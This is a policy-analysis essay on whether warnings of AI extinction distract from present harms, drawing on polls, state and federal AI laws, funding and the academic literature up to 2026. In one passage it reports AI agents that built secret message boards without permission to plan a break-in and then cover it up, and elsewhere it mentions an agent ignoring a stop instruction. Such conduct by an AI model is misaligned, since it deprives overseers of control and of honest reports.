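In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. If the extinction warnings had made people care less about everyday harms, that share should have fallen. The measure is crude, though, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone might also say that it will do harm in daily life.

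Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even in the month of Coxon's resignation, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. This suggests that most had heard the warnings without adopting the whole view behind them.

A few days earlier, the AP-NORC Center had surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. But people rated each goal separately, as in the Zurich experiments, so the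 poll does not show which goal they would choose if the government could pursue only one.

Polls that repeat a question are better evidence about distraction, because they can show whether one fear grows as another shrinks. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. In November, after the statement on extinction and the British summit, YouGov found 18 and 25 percent. The statement, the best-known warning of that year, evidently caused no lasting rise in fear.

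YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. If fear of extinction displaced other worries, liberals should by now care less than conservatives about present harms. The AP-NORC poll gives no sign of this for jobs, since similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers.

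In another comparison, YouGov found that fear of extinction had risen since March 2025 and that slightly more people were also very concerned about particular harms. Fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, the only change that might suggest distraction. But Quinnipiac found growing concern about jobs. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities in general rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, and the share afraid for their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent.

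These trends have the same weakness as the search data. AI became far more capable over these years, which could have increased every fear about it and hidden a small distraction effect. Repeated polls can rule out a collapse in concern about present harms, but they can't show how concerned people would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. People who say they are "concerned" could mean that they think extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. When Pew Research Center offered one, 37 percent chose it, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. More people were negative than positive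 in all five surveys, but these overall ratings don't show which danger people had in mind.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said they were rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. ChatGPT became famous and the extinction statement appeared in the same year as the rise, so either could have caused it.

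Almost all of this evidence is American. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries worry a good deal. Warnings of extinction might have different effects in countries where most people expect AI to improve their lives.

People can also say that something is frightening without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, people likewise ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Most of the public gave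 both extinction and biased software lower priority than subjects that had little to do with AI.

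## Have laws and funding been drawn away from present harms?

Warnings of extinction might change laws and budgets without changing public opinion, because a voter can fear two dangers at once, but a legislature has to choose which bills to vote on and a government has to choose which research to pay for. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This version of the Distraction Argument is easier to check than most because laws and grants leave a public record.

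### The summit, the order and the veto

In the summer of 2023, the critics had good reason to worry. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading AI developers. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out that these covered only models more powerful than any then available, so the companies promised little about the products they were already selling. Sam Altman had told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today", and had dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also feared that if governments treated AI as a matter of national security, they would discuss it in forums like the G7, where civil rights groups are not represented.

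Most of the sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to extinction. The organizers thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal with bias and misinformation better than the summit could. Britain's own record on such harms is mixed. Six days before the summit, its Online Safety Act became law and made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But in 2025 Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions about people, mainly to help businesses.

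President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered both kinds of danger. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and directed federal agencies to act on bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive" soon after making her complaint about legislative attention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

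In California in 2024, legislation on present harms fared better. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that he gave two reasons for the veto: the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and it covered only the biggest models, although smaller, specialized ones could do as much damage. The second reason is close to what critics of extinction talk had been saying.

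### What the states passed next

A year later Newsom signed a different bill on catastrophic risk, and New York passed a similar one. Both laws require developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to adopt safety frameworks, assess the gravest risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The total number of state AI laws passed rose from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a report by the tracking service MultiState. This increase suggests that the frontier laws did not keep legislators from acting on other AI subjects.

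The totals depend heavily on what people count. For 2025, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, counted 73 laws, while *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counted 159. Many of these laws set rules for state agencies or create task forces. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found only 26 that directly regulated AI companies. The two frontier laws would be a small minority even of those 26.

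Bills that did not pass show a similar pattern. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), frontier and foundation models account for 2.9 percent of the state bills tracked, compared with 9.6 percent for employment and 8.8 percent for health. A separate "AI safety" category accounts for another 5.4 percent. Even if every bill in that category concerned catastrophe, the two categories together would still be smaller than either employment or health.

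Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, continued the count into this year.

| Laws enacted by US states | 2025 | 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 | 109 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Safety duties for frontier developers | 2 | 0 |

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a user's friend or partner. Most of the new laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and precautions about self-harm and sexual content involving minors. States also passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, and 28 laws on data centers that do not appear in the table. As of July 1, Illinois had passed a frontier bill but not yet enacted it. By October it had enacted the bill, joining California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Connecticut adopted only the model's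 protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

The number of laws does not measure their importance. A single frontier AI law binds all the leading developers, while a Nebraska law on dynamic pricing affects only some shops in that state. Still, these numbers give little reason to think that state legislators have focused mostly on superintelligence.

Critics could point to bias, the harm they mention most often, as an exception, because efforts to legislate against it suffered setbacks just as the first frontier laws arrived. In 2025 legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, and all of them failed. Colorado had passed such a law in 2024 but cut it back severely in 2026, before it took effect.

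Other causes explain the retreat from bias legislation better than the Distraction Argument does, though the timing fits that argument. Brennen and his colleagues attribute the retreat partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs. The administration also steered states toward other present harms. In a December 2025 executive order, it threatened to challenge state AI laws in court but listed child safety and data centers among the subjects that states could still regulate, and both then attracted a great deal of legislation. If another AI issue drew state legislators' attention away from bias, it was more likely chatbots that talk to children than existential risk.

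States also still passed some laws against discrimination involving AI. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, new employment laws require audits and impose duties to prevent discrimination, in addition to requiring employers to tell applicants that they use AI. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would forbid employers to fire or discipline anyone solely because of a computer's output. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September, and that he had already signed bills on chatbots and independent audits.

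States enacted 109 laws in early 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 they had enacted by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing any fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suspects federal pressure caused the decline. Jacob Coxon's resignation cannot have caused it, because he resigned two months after the count ended. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then, so any effect of his resignation on state laws will not be visible before 2027.

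The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only federal statute from 2023 to 2025 in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, a list of AI laws that affect private companies. The Act addresses a present harm, the publication of intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

### Europe's single statute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of danger. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, dealt almost entirely with how people use AI. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes loss of control.

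Most provisions of the EU's AI Act still concern how AI is used. The Act bans eight practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and regulates "high-risk" systems in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August.

The high-risk rules were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, without a similar delay for the duties on the most powerful models. Its reasons were that technical standards were not ready and that businesses found the rules too costly, and both would have applied even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A critic could still fairly say that European officials were in less of a hurry to protect job applicants than to inspect large models.

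### Who gets the money?

The funding figures are patchier, but they show no obvious fall in private donations for work on present harms. In November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over how many years. The Ford Foundation's support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 a year under a 2021 grant to $550,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. In October 2025 a coalition of foundations called Humanity AI announced $500 million over five years for subjects such as jobs, education and democracy.

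Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research. That was one call among many grants, so the amount can't be compared directly with a five-year total. But the donors to work on catastrophic risk and on present harms are mostly different people with different aims, which supports Scott Alexander's view that little of this money would have gone to work on present harms.

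The critics have a better example in public funding. In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Two months later it announced £31 million, about a third as much, for Responsible AI UK, a university program concerned largely with how AI affects people now. When the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology minister said judging bias was not its job, although it gained a team to work on fraud and child abuse images.

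Still, the comparison does not show how ministers would have spent £100 million if nobody had feared superintelligence. One of the taskforce's original purposes was to help Britain compete in AI, so some of the money might have gone into building models faster.

### The price of a federal law

Congress could also trade away laws on present harms even if people remained just as concerned about those harms. AI companies dislike following different rules in different states. Congress could pass one national law on catastrophic risk and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI themselves, which is called preemption. Tenants and job applicants would then lose the protection of state AI laws as part of a deal to reduce the risk of extinction.

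The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that Republican senators proposed in 2025. It had nothing to do with extinction, and the senators offered no safety law in exchange. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits twice a year. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

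Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) has a more alarming headline than its contents support. The article explains that states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and privacy. For example, a state could punish a landlord for using biased screening software.

But the draft bill would override some protections against present harms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identifies two in California. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which helps artists and writers find out whether a company has used their work. The other requires watermarks that help people recognize AI-generated content, and the draft would override part of it. These are the clearest cases of a catastrophic-risk bill threatening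 laws on present harms.

The boundary between development and use could also cause trouble. Suppose a state required developers to test a model for racial bias before selling it to employers. A company could argue that the requirement regulates how it builds the model, and a court might agree. The state could then act only against the employers, who are often less able than the developer to find or fix the bias.

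The laws most exposed to the override were those on catastrophic risk. The federal law would supersede the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so groups that worry about superintelligence were among the draft's opponents. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In July the draft's sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

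### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Many safety advocates thought the bill did not meet Anthropic's own standard.

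*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for AI safety, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

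Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and would have 72 hours to warn the department of an imminent risk. The companies could choose and pay the evaluators, who would need no license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that the bill treated state laws much as the FRONTIER Act did, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but the bill did not mention the harm of leaving it available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim credited the bill with better rules than the FRONTIER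 Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino conceded that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He compared the bill's preemption of state laws to that in federal laws on nuclear safety and medical devices, and said it should be "scalpel-like". He said states would keep their rules on children, whistleblowers and liability, and that a new version would make clearer that they could also set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut a model down. He acknowledged that preemption was part of a bargain, writing that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation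 somewhere.

Cimino had said that a court could act as quickly against a dangerous model as against a dangerous workplace. Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an AI could be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He also accused Anthropic of putting its business first. But Anthropic had recently experienced the opposite problem, when the government forced it to withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks that summer without an established procedure for doing so.

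The loudest objections to the bill came from people who fear catastrophe, and that is the important point for the Distraction Argument. They objected because the bill would have replaced the states' catastrophic-risk laws with something they considered weaker. The bill would have left civil-rights law in place, so it would not have taken much from victims of biased software. But it would not have helped them either, since a program that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would never meet a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

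People who care about present harms still have reason to watch such bills closely. Negotiators can widen an override of state laws at the last minute to win a few votes, and after passing one large AI law Congress may feel it has dealt with the subject. That danger does not seem immediate. Epstein Becker Green thinks Congress is unlikely to override state laws soon, and the members elected in November may want different terms.

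### Remedies that help with both

Legal liability appeals to both camps because a company that has to pay for the damage its product does will take more care, whatever the damage is. But liability works better for present harms. Someone the police arrest because of faulty face recognition can sue, while after an extinction there would be no plaintiff, court or company. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents with similar causes, such as the break-ins of 2026.

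Jones (2026) notes in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a trade association's summary, that Illinois now requires independent audits of some large frontier developers and that employment laws increasingly require audits too. These audits test for different things. One auditor checks whether a model will help someone make a virus or will try to evade its overseers, while another compares how often a program rejects equally qualified men and women. But both need access to the system, enough independence to report bad results, and a regulator who reads them. Bullock's worry about cheap and undemanding evaluators applies just as much to a firm that certifies hiring software.

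Incident reporting could serve both concerns if the threshold were low enough. A rule that covers only disasters with 50 victims would miss nearly all present harms and most of the early warnings that researchers on loss of control want to see. For example, an agent that ignores an instruction to stop may be worth reporting even if it does only $200 worth of damage.

Limits on military use also have support from both sides. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That reduces the chance of a mistaken launch today and keeps a future AI from controlling the most dangerous weapons it could have access to. A ban on smaller autonomous weapons would protect civilians in current wars more than it would protect against a superintelligence, which could probably find other ways to cause harm. Lawmakers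 have largely not regulated military uses of AI. The European AI Act, for example, does not apply to military systems.

### Remedies that conflict

The two camps disagree most sharply about open weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and when a company publishes them, anyone can run, study and change the model. Researchers can look for bias without asking the company's permission, and hospitals and small firms don't have to depend on a few large companies. But nobody can recall a model after publication, and users can remove its safeguards. Someone who fears misaligned or stolen superintelligence may see publication as the one mistake that no later law can fix. Requiring a license to train advanced models divides people in much the same way. O'Shaughnessy warned that such a requirement would make it hard for open-source developers to compete.

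A pause in training larger models would not help people whom existing software has harmed, and it might entrench today's market leaders. Dozens of American cities, however, have temporarily stopped the construction of data centers, mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise. People who want to slow the race to superintelligence may also welcome this, since fewer data centers mean less computing power. The two groups' interests overlap only partly, because a company that cannot build in one town can usually build in another, which relieves the first town's residents but slows the race very little.

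Swoboda and colleagues give cleaning training data as an example of a trade-off. It causes a quieter disagreement, mostly about priorities, since few people object to cleaner data. The same engineers could also remove instructions for making biological weapons, but their time is limited, and a company that has to choose will please only one camp.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

Several academics have tried to end the dispute by showing that the two agendas belong together. In an early attempt, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, called the division into two camps a mistake. They argued that problems with today's systems can grow into the problems of later ones, and that the rules and institutions people build now will shape how they deal with more powerful AI. On this view, a regulator who learns to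 inspect hiring software is also preparing for harder inspections later.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused much of the trouble. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they separate four questions that people conflate when they use these labels: how advanced the AI causing a risk would be, how soon the effects would be felt and how long they would last, how certain the risk is, and how extreme it would be. A dictatorship that uses existing face recognition to make itself permanent would involve present technology and extreme, lasting effects. It fits neither camp's usual list, but both have reason to work on it. Prunkl later examined the Distraction Argument with Swoboda.

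In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argue that people should evaluate a risk separately from the politics around it. Whether a superintelligence could escape control is a separate question from whether Sam Altman benefits from discussing it. They expect disagreement about probabilities to continue, but warn that if the short-term and long-term camps cannot talk to each other, society may manage neither kind of risk.

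These proposals all work best for people who already accept that both dangers are real. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to give it half of a hearing, however clearly Prunkl and Whittlestone sort the risks. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years will not want to devote one of those years to hiring software. They disagree about how likely the dangers are, and better vocabulary cannot settle that.

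Combining the two agendas can also make legislation harder to pass. In 2025 the frontier AI bills in California and New York became law, while every broad bill against algorithmic discrimination failed. If sponsors had put both subjects in one bill, opponents of either would have had a reason to vote against it.

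## How has the dispute changed the public discussion of AI?

In January 2015, people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the fear was overblown signed the same open letter. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, circulated it to find common ground between them. The signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but also Oren Etzioni, an AI professor who thought one-sided media coverage of the risks was hurting the field's reputation.

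The four-paragraph letter called for research on how to make AI beneficial. An accompanying twelve-page document listed subjects to study, including autonomous weapons, privacy, lost jobs and the control of a superintelligence, and people could sign the letter without ranking these dangers.

The Statement on AI Risk, published on May 30, 2023, was a single sentence. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested the short format because more people could agree on one sentence than on a long letter. The sentence compared extinction by AI to pandemics and nuclear war and mentioned no other danger from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

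The statement's short format attracted signatures but also made it look like a ranking of risks. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should concentrate on known harms instead of speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the statement's publisher, answered that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

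Some of the signers, however, did rank the dangers. Tegmark, who had looked for common ground in 2015, told an interviewer in 2023 that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton ranked them in Rolling Stone as well as on CNN, calling machines more intelligent than us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

The hostility began before the statement. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described a "near-term" camp that called long-term concerns a distraction, and a "long-term" camp in which some people thought their own problems were far more important than everyone else's. This was mostly an argument among academics, but after May 2023 newspapers reported it as a quarrel between "AI safety", which tries to keep very capable systems under control, and "AI ethics", which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

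### Do the two camps read each other?

Papers on AI ethics and AI safety mostly don't engage with each other's field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The rest were safety papers, including many that safety laboratories had posted online without peer review. A language model read nearly all of the papers in full and scored how seriously each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

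| How papers treat the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention it | 75% | 60% |
| Mention it without engaging | 21% | 34% |
| Reject its way of framing the problem | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Place its concerns beside their own | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Try to solve a problem the fields share | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. Someone who writes about how robots explore a room, for example, has no particular reason to discuss hiring software. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores.

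Very little of the AI ethics and safety literature is open dispute, with only 32 papers attacking the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped the co-authorship links between authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same category, though 51 percent of those authors had published work containing keywords from both fields.

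Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking the two camps. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from a few prolific authors connecting everyone. The length of the chains is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. This gap is real but smaller than the word "schism" in their paper suggests.

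A third study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), bears more directly on whether safety has displaced ethics. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent throughout, so safety overtook ethics without shrinking it. At the large technical conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, but that can't be determined from these counts.

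Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in the study were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability, training models to behave well, or attacking them to find weaknesses, and much of this is work on models people use today. Critics who think safety researchers write mostly about doomsday are wrong, at least about these conferences. Safety researchers who say they are working to prevent a catastrophe also need to explain these numbers, though a lot of their work appears in blog posts and online papers that Silva and Oduro did not count.

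### The "real problems" change

The journalist Kelsey Piper has observed that critics have changed which "real problems" they contrast with extinction. They used to name algorithmic bias, but by 2026 they were more likely to name swarms of AI agents and autonomous weapons.

The break-in at Hugging Face explains part of the change. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) summarizes a 91-page report by outside researchers whom OpenAI had asked to investigate. About 1,200 agents took part, using secret message boards they had built without permission to plan the attack and then try to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an impression, not a measurement, and the agents had started from a task that people gave them. But agents that hide their actions are much closer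 to what Yudkowsky worried about than a biased hiring program is.

An agent swarm is both a present harm, because it has already done damage, and a case of misalignment, because it did things its makers did not intend. Anyone who says we should worry about swarms instead of unfriendly AI has therefore accepted much of the argument for worrying about unfriendly AI.

Military AI has also changed the dispute. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, and complains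 that the technology industry is too busy imagining rogue machines to notice.

In 2023 critics usually contrasted a small, certain harm with a huge, speculative one, whereas Biddle contrasts two ways for everyone to die. The AI he describes has no goals of its own but is wrong, and the danger comes from people who believe it. This is a strong argument for controls on military AI, and it doesn't require anyone to play down the risk of extinction. The story also fits poorly with the claim that warnings about rogue AI crowd out everything else, since CNN published it ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned, at the height of the alarm.

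Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) suggests that the two subjects might be connected because exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. The Special Operations analyst may well have trusted the model too much. But a warning that nobody can control such a model should make a general more hesitant to use it.

### The left divides

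On September 14, 2026, two left-wing American publications ran opposing articles on warnings about AI risk. In The Nation, Futrelle attacked "AI risk deniers", a phrase that recalls climate change deniers, and compared the year's incidents to cockroaches, which rarely come alone. In The Intercept, Lennard called the warnings a distraction and objected to a "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" that leaves out data centers and war machines.

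Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published Richard Seymour's attack on doomsaying as a sales pitch on September 16 and Leigh Phillips's reply that the risk is real the next day. Other outlets mostly sided with Seymour. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes fear of AI as a corporate distraction meant to win favorable regulations. Higdon argues in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* (2026) that the industry uses its fantasies to cover up weak finances and fend off demands for regulation.

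These writers disagree less about what to do. Nearly all of them want governments to restrain AI companies. Phillips wants both unions and regulators to put pressure on the industry, without treating whistleblowers as tech bros or the workers who build data centers as class traitors. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published the day Coxon resigned, counts extreme disruption of the labor market among the existential risks and says that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. A socialist who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale could still support the pause because it would weaken the companies.

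That alliance would break down if a government took over the companies. If private ownership is the main danger, a publicly owned laboratory under democratic control could safely continue the work. But if the main danger is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, public ownership would help only to the extent that it made people more willing to stop the work.

### The Pentagon, the president and the midterms

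Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon two days after the resignation. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he told a defense conference it is easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about putting 40 percent of Americans out of work and destroying humanity. He attributed both worries to "fear of data centers, fear of change", and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harm.

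Michael was dismissing both camps. Critics of extinction talk regard mass unemployment as one of the real problems it hides, but Michael, an official trying to speed up the military's use of AI, treated warnings of extinction and of unemployment as two versions of the same complaint. He also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon had rejected them and declared the company a threat to its supply chain. Michael wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". Anthropic, which warns of extinction, was demanding the kind of limits on military AI that Biddle asks for.

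President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Lennard called the same fear a distraction that day, though she wanted much tighter control of AI companies and he did not. By early November, Trump had stopped treating the danger as imaginary. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But he had agreed to very little, and on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

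The midterm elections fell between those two remarks. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These are all present harms or close to it, and politicians were still campaigning on them eight weeks after a widely read extinction warning.

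This is some evidence against the Distraction Argument, but candidates choose subjects that voters already care about. Algorithmic bias, the harm at the center of the dispute in 2023, was not among the main subjects. AI also seems to have decided few contests. The newsletter Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor AI safety did well, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas.

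### What the either-or format leaves out

A week after Coxon resigned, the news site Zeteo published two essays on successive days, which its editor-in-chief described as coming "from each side of this contentious issue". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) repeated the warning from his book with Yudkowsky. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argued that such stories attract press and investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

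Pairing essays by Soares and Marx was a fair way to handle the disagreement and gave each view a capable advocate, but the essays answered different questions. Soares wrote about what a superintelligence would do, and Marx wrote largely about who benefits from the story about it. Both could be right, so readers who treat the essays as opposite answers have to reject one of them for no reason. The title of *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarizes the problem well.

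The two-sided format also affects who gets to speak. An editor who needs two clear sides will look for someone certain of doom and someone certain that it is nonsense. Soares's book was a bestseller, and Marx, a technology critic, hosts a popular podcast. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent and tests chatbots for bias makes a poor opponent for either of them. Tenants rejected by screening software also have no obvious place in such a debate, although people who argue that extinction is a distraction often cite them.

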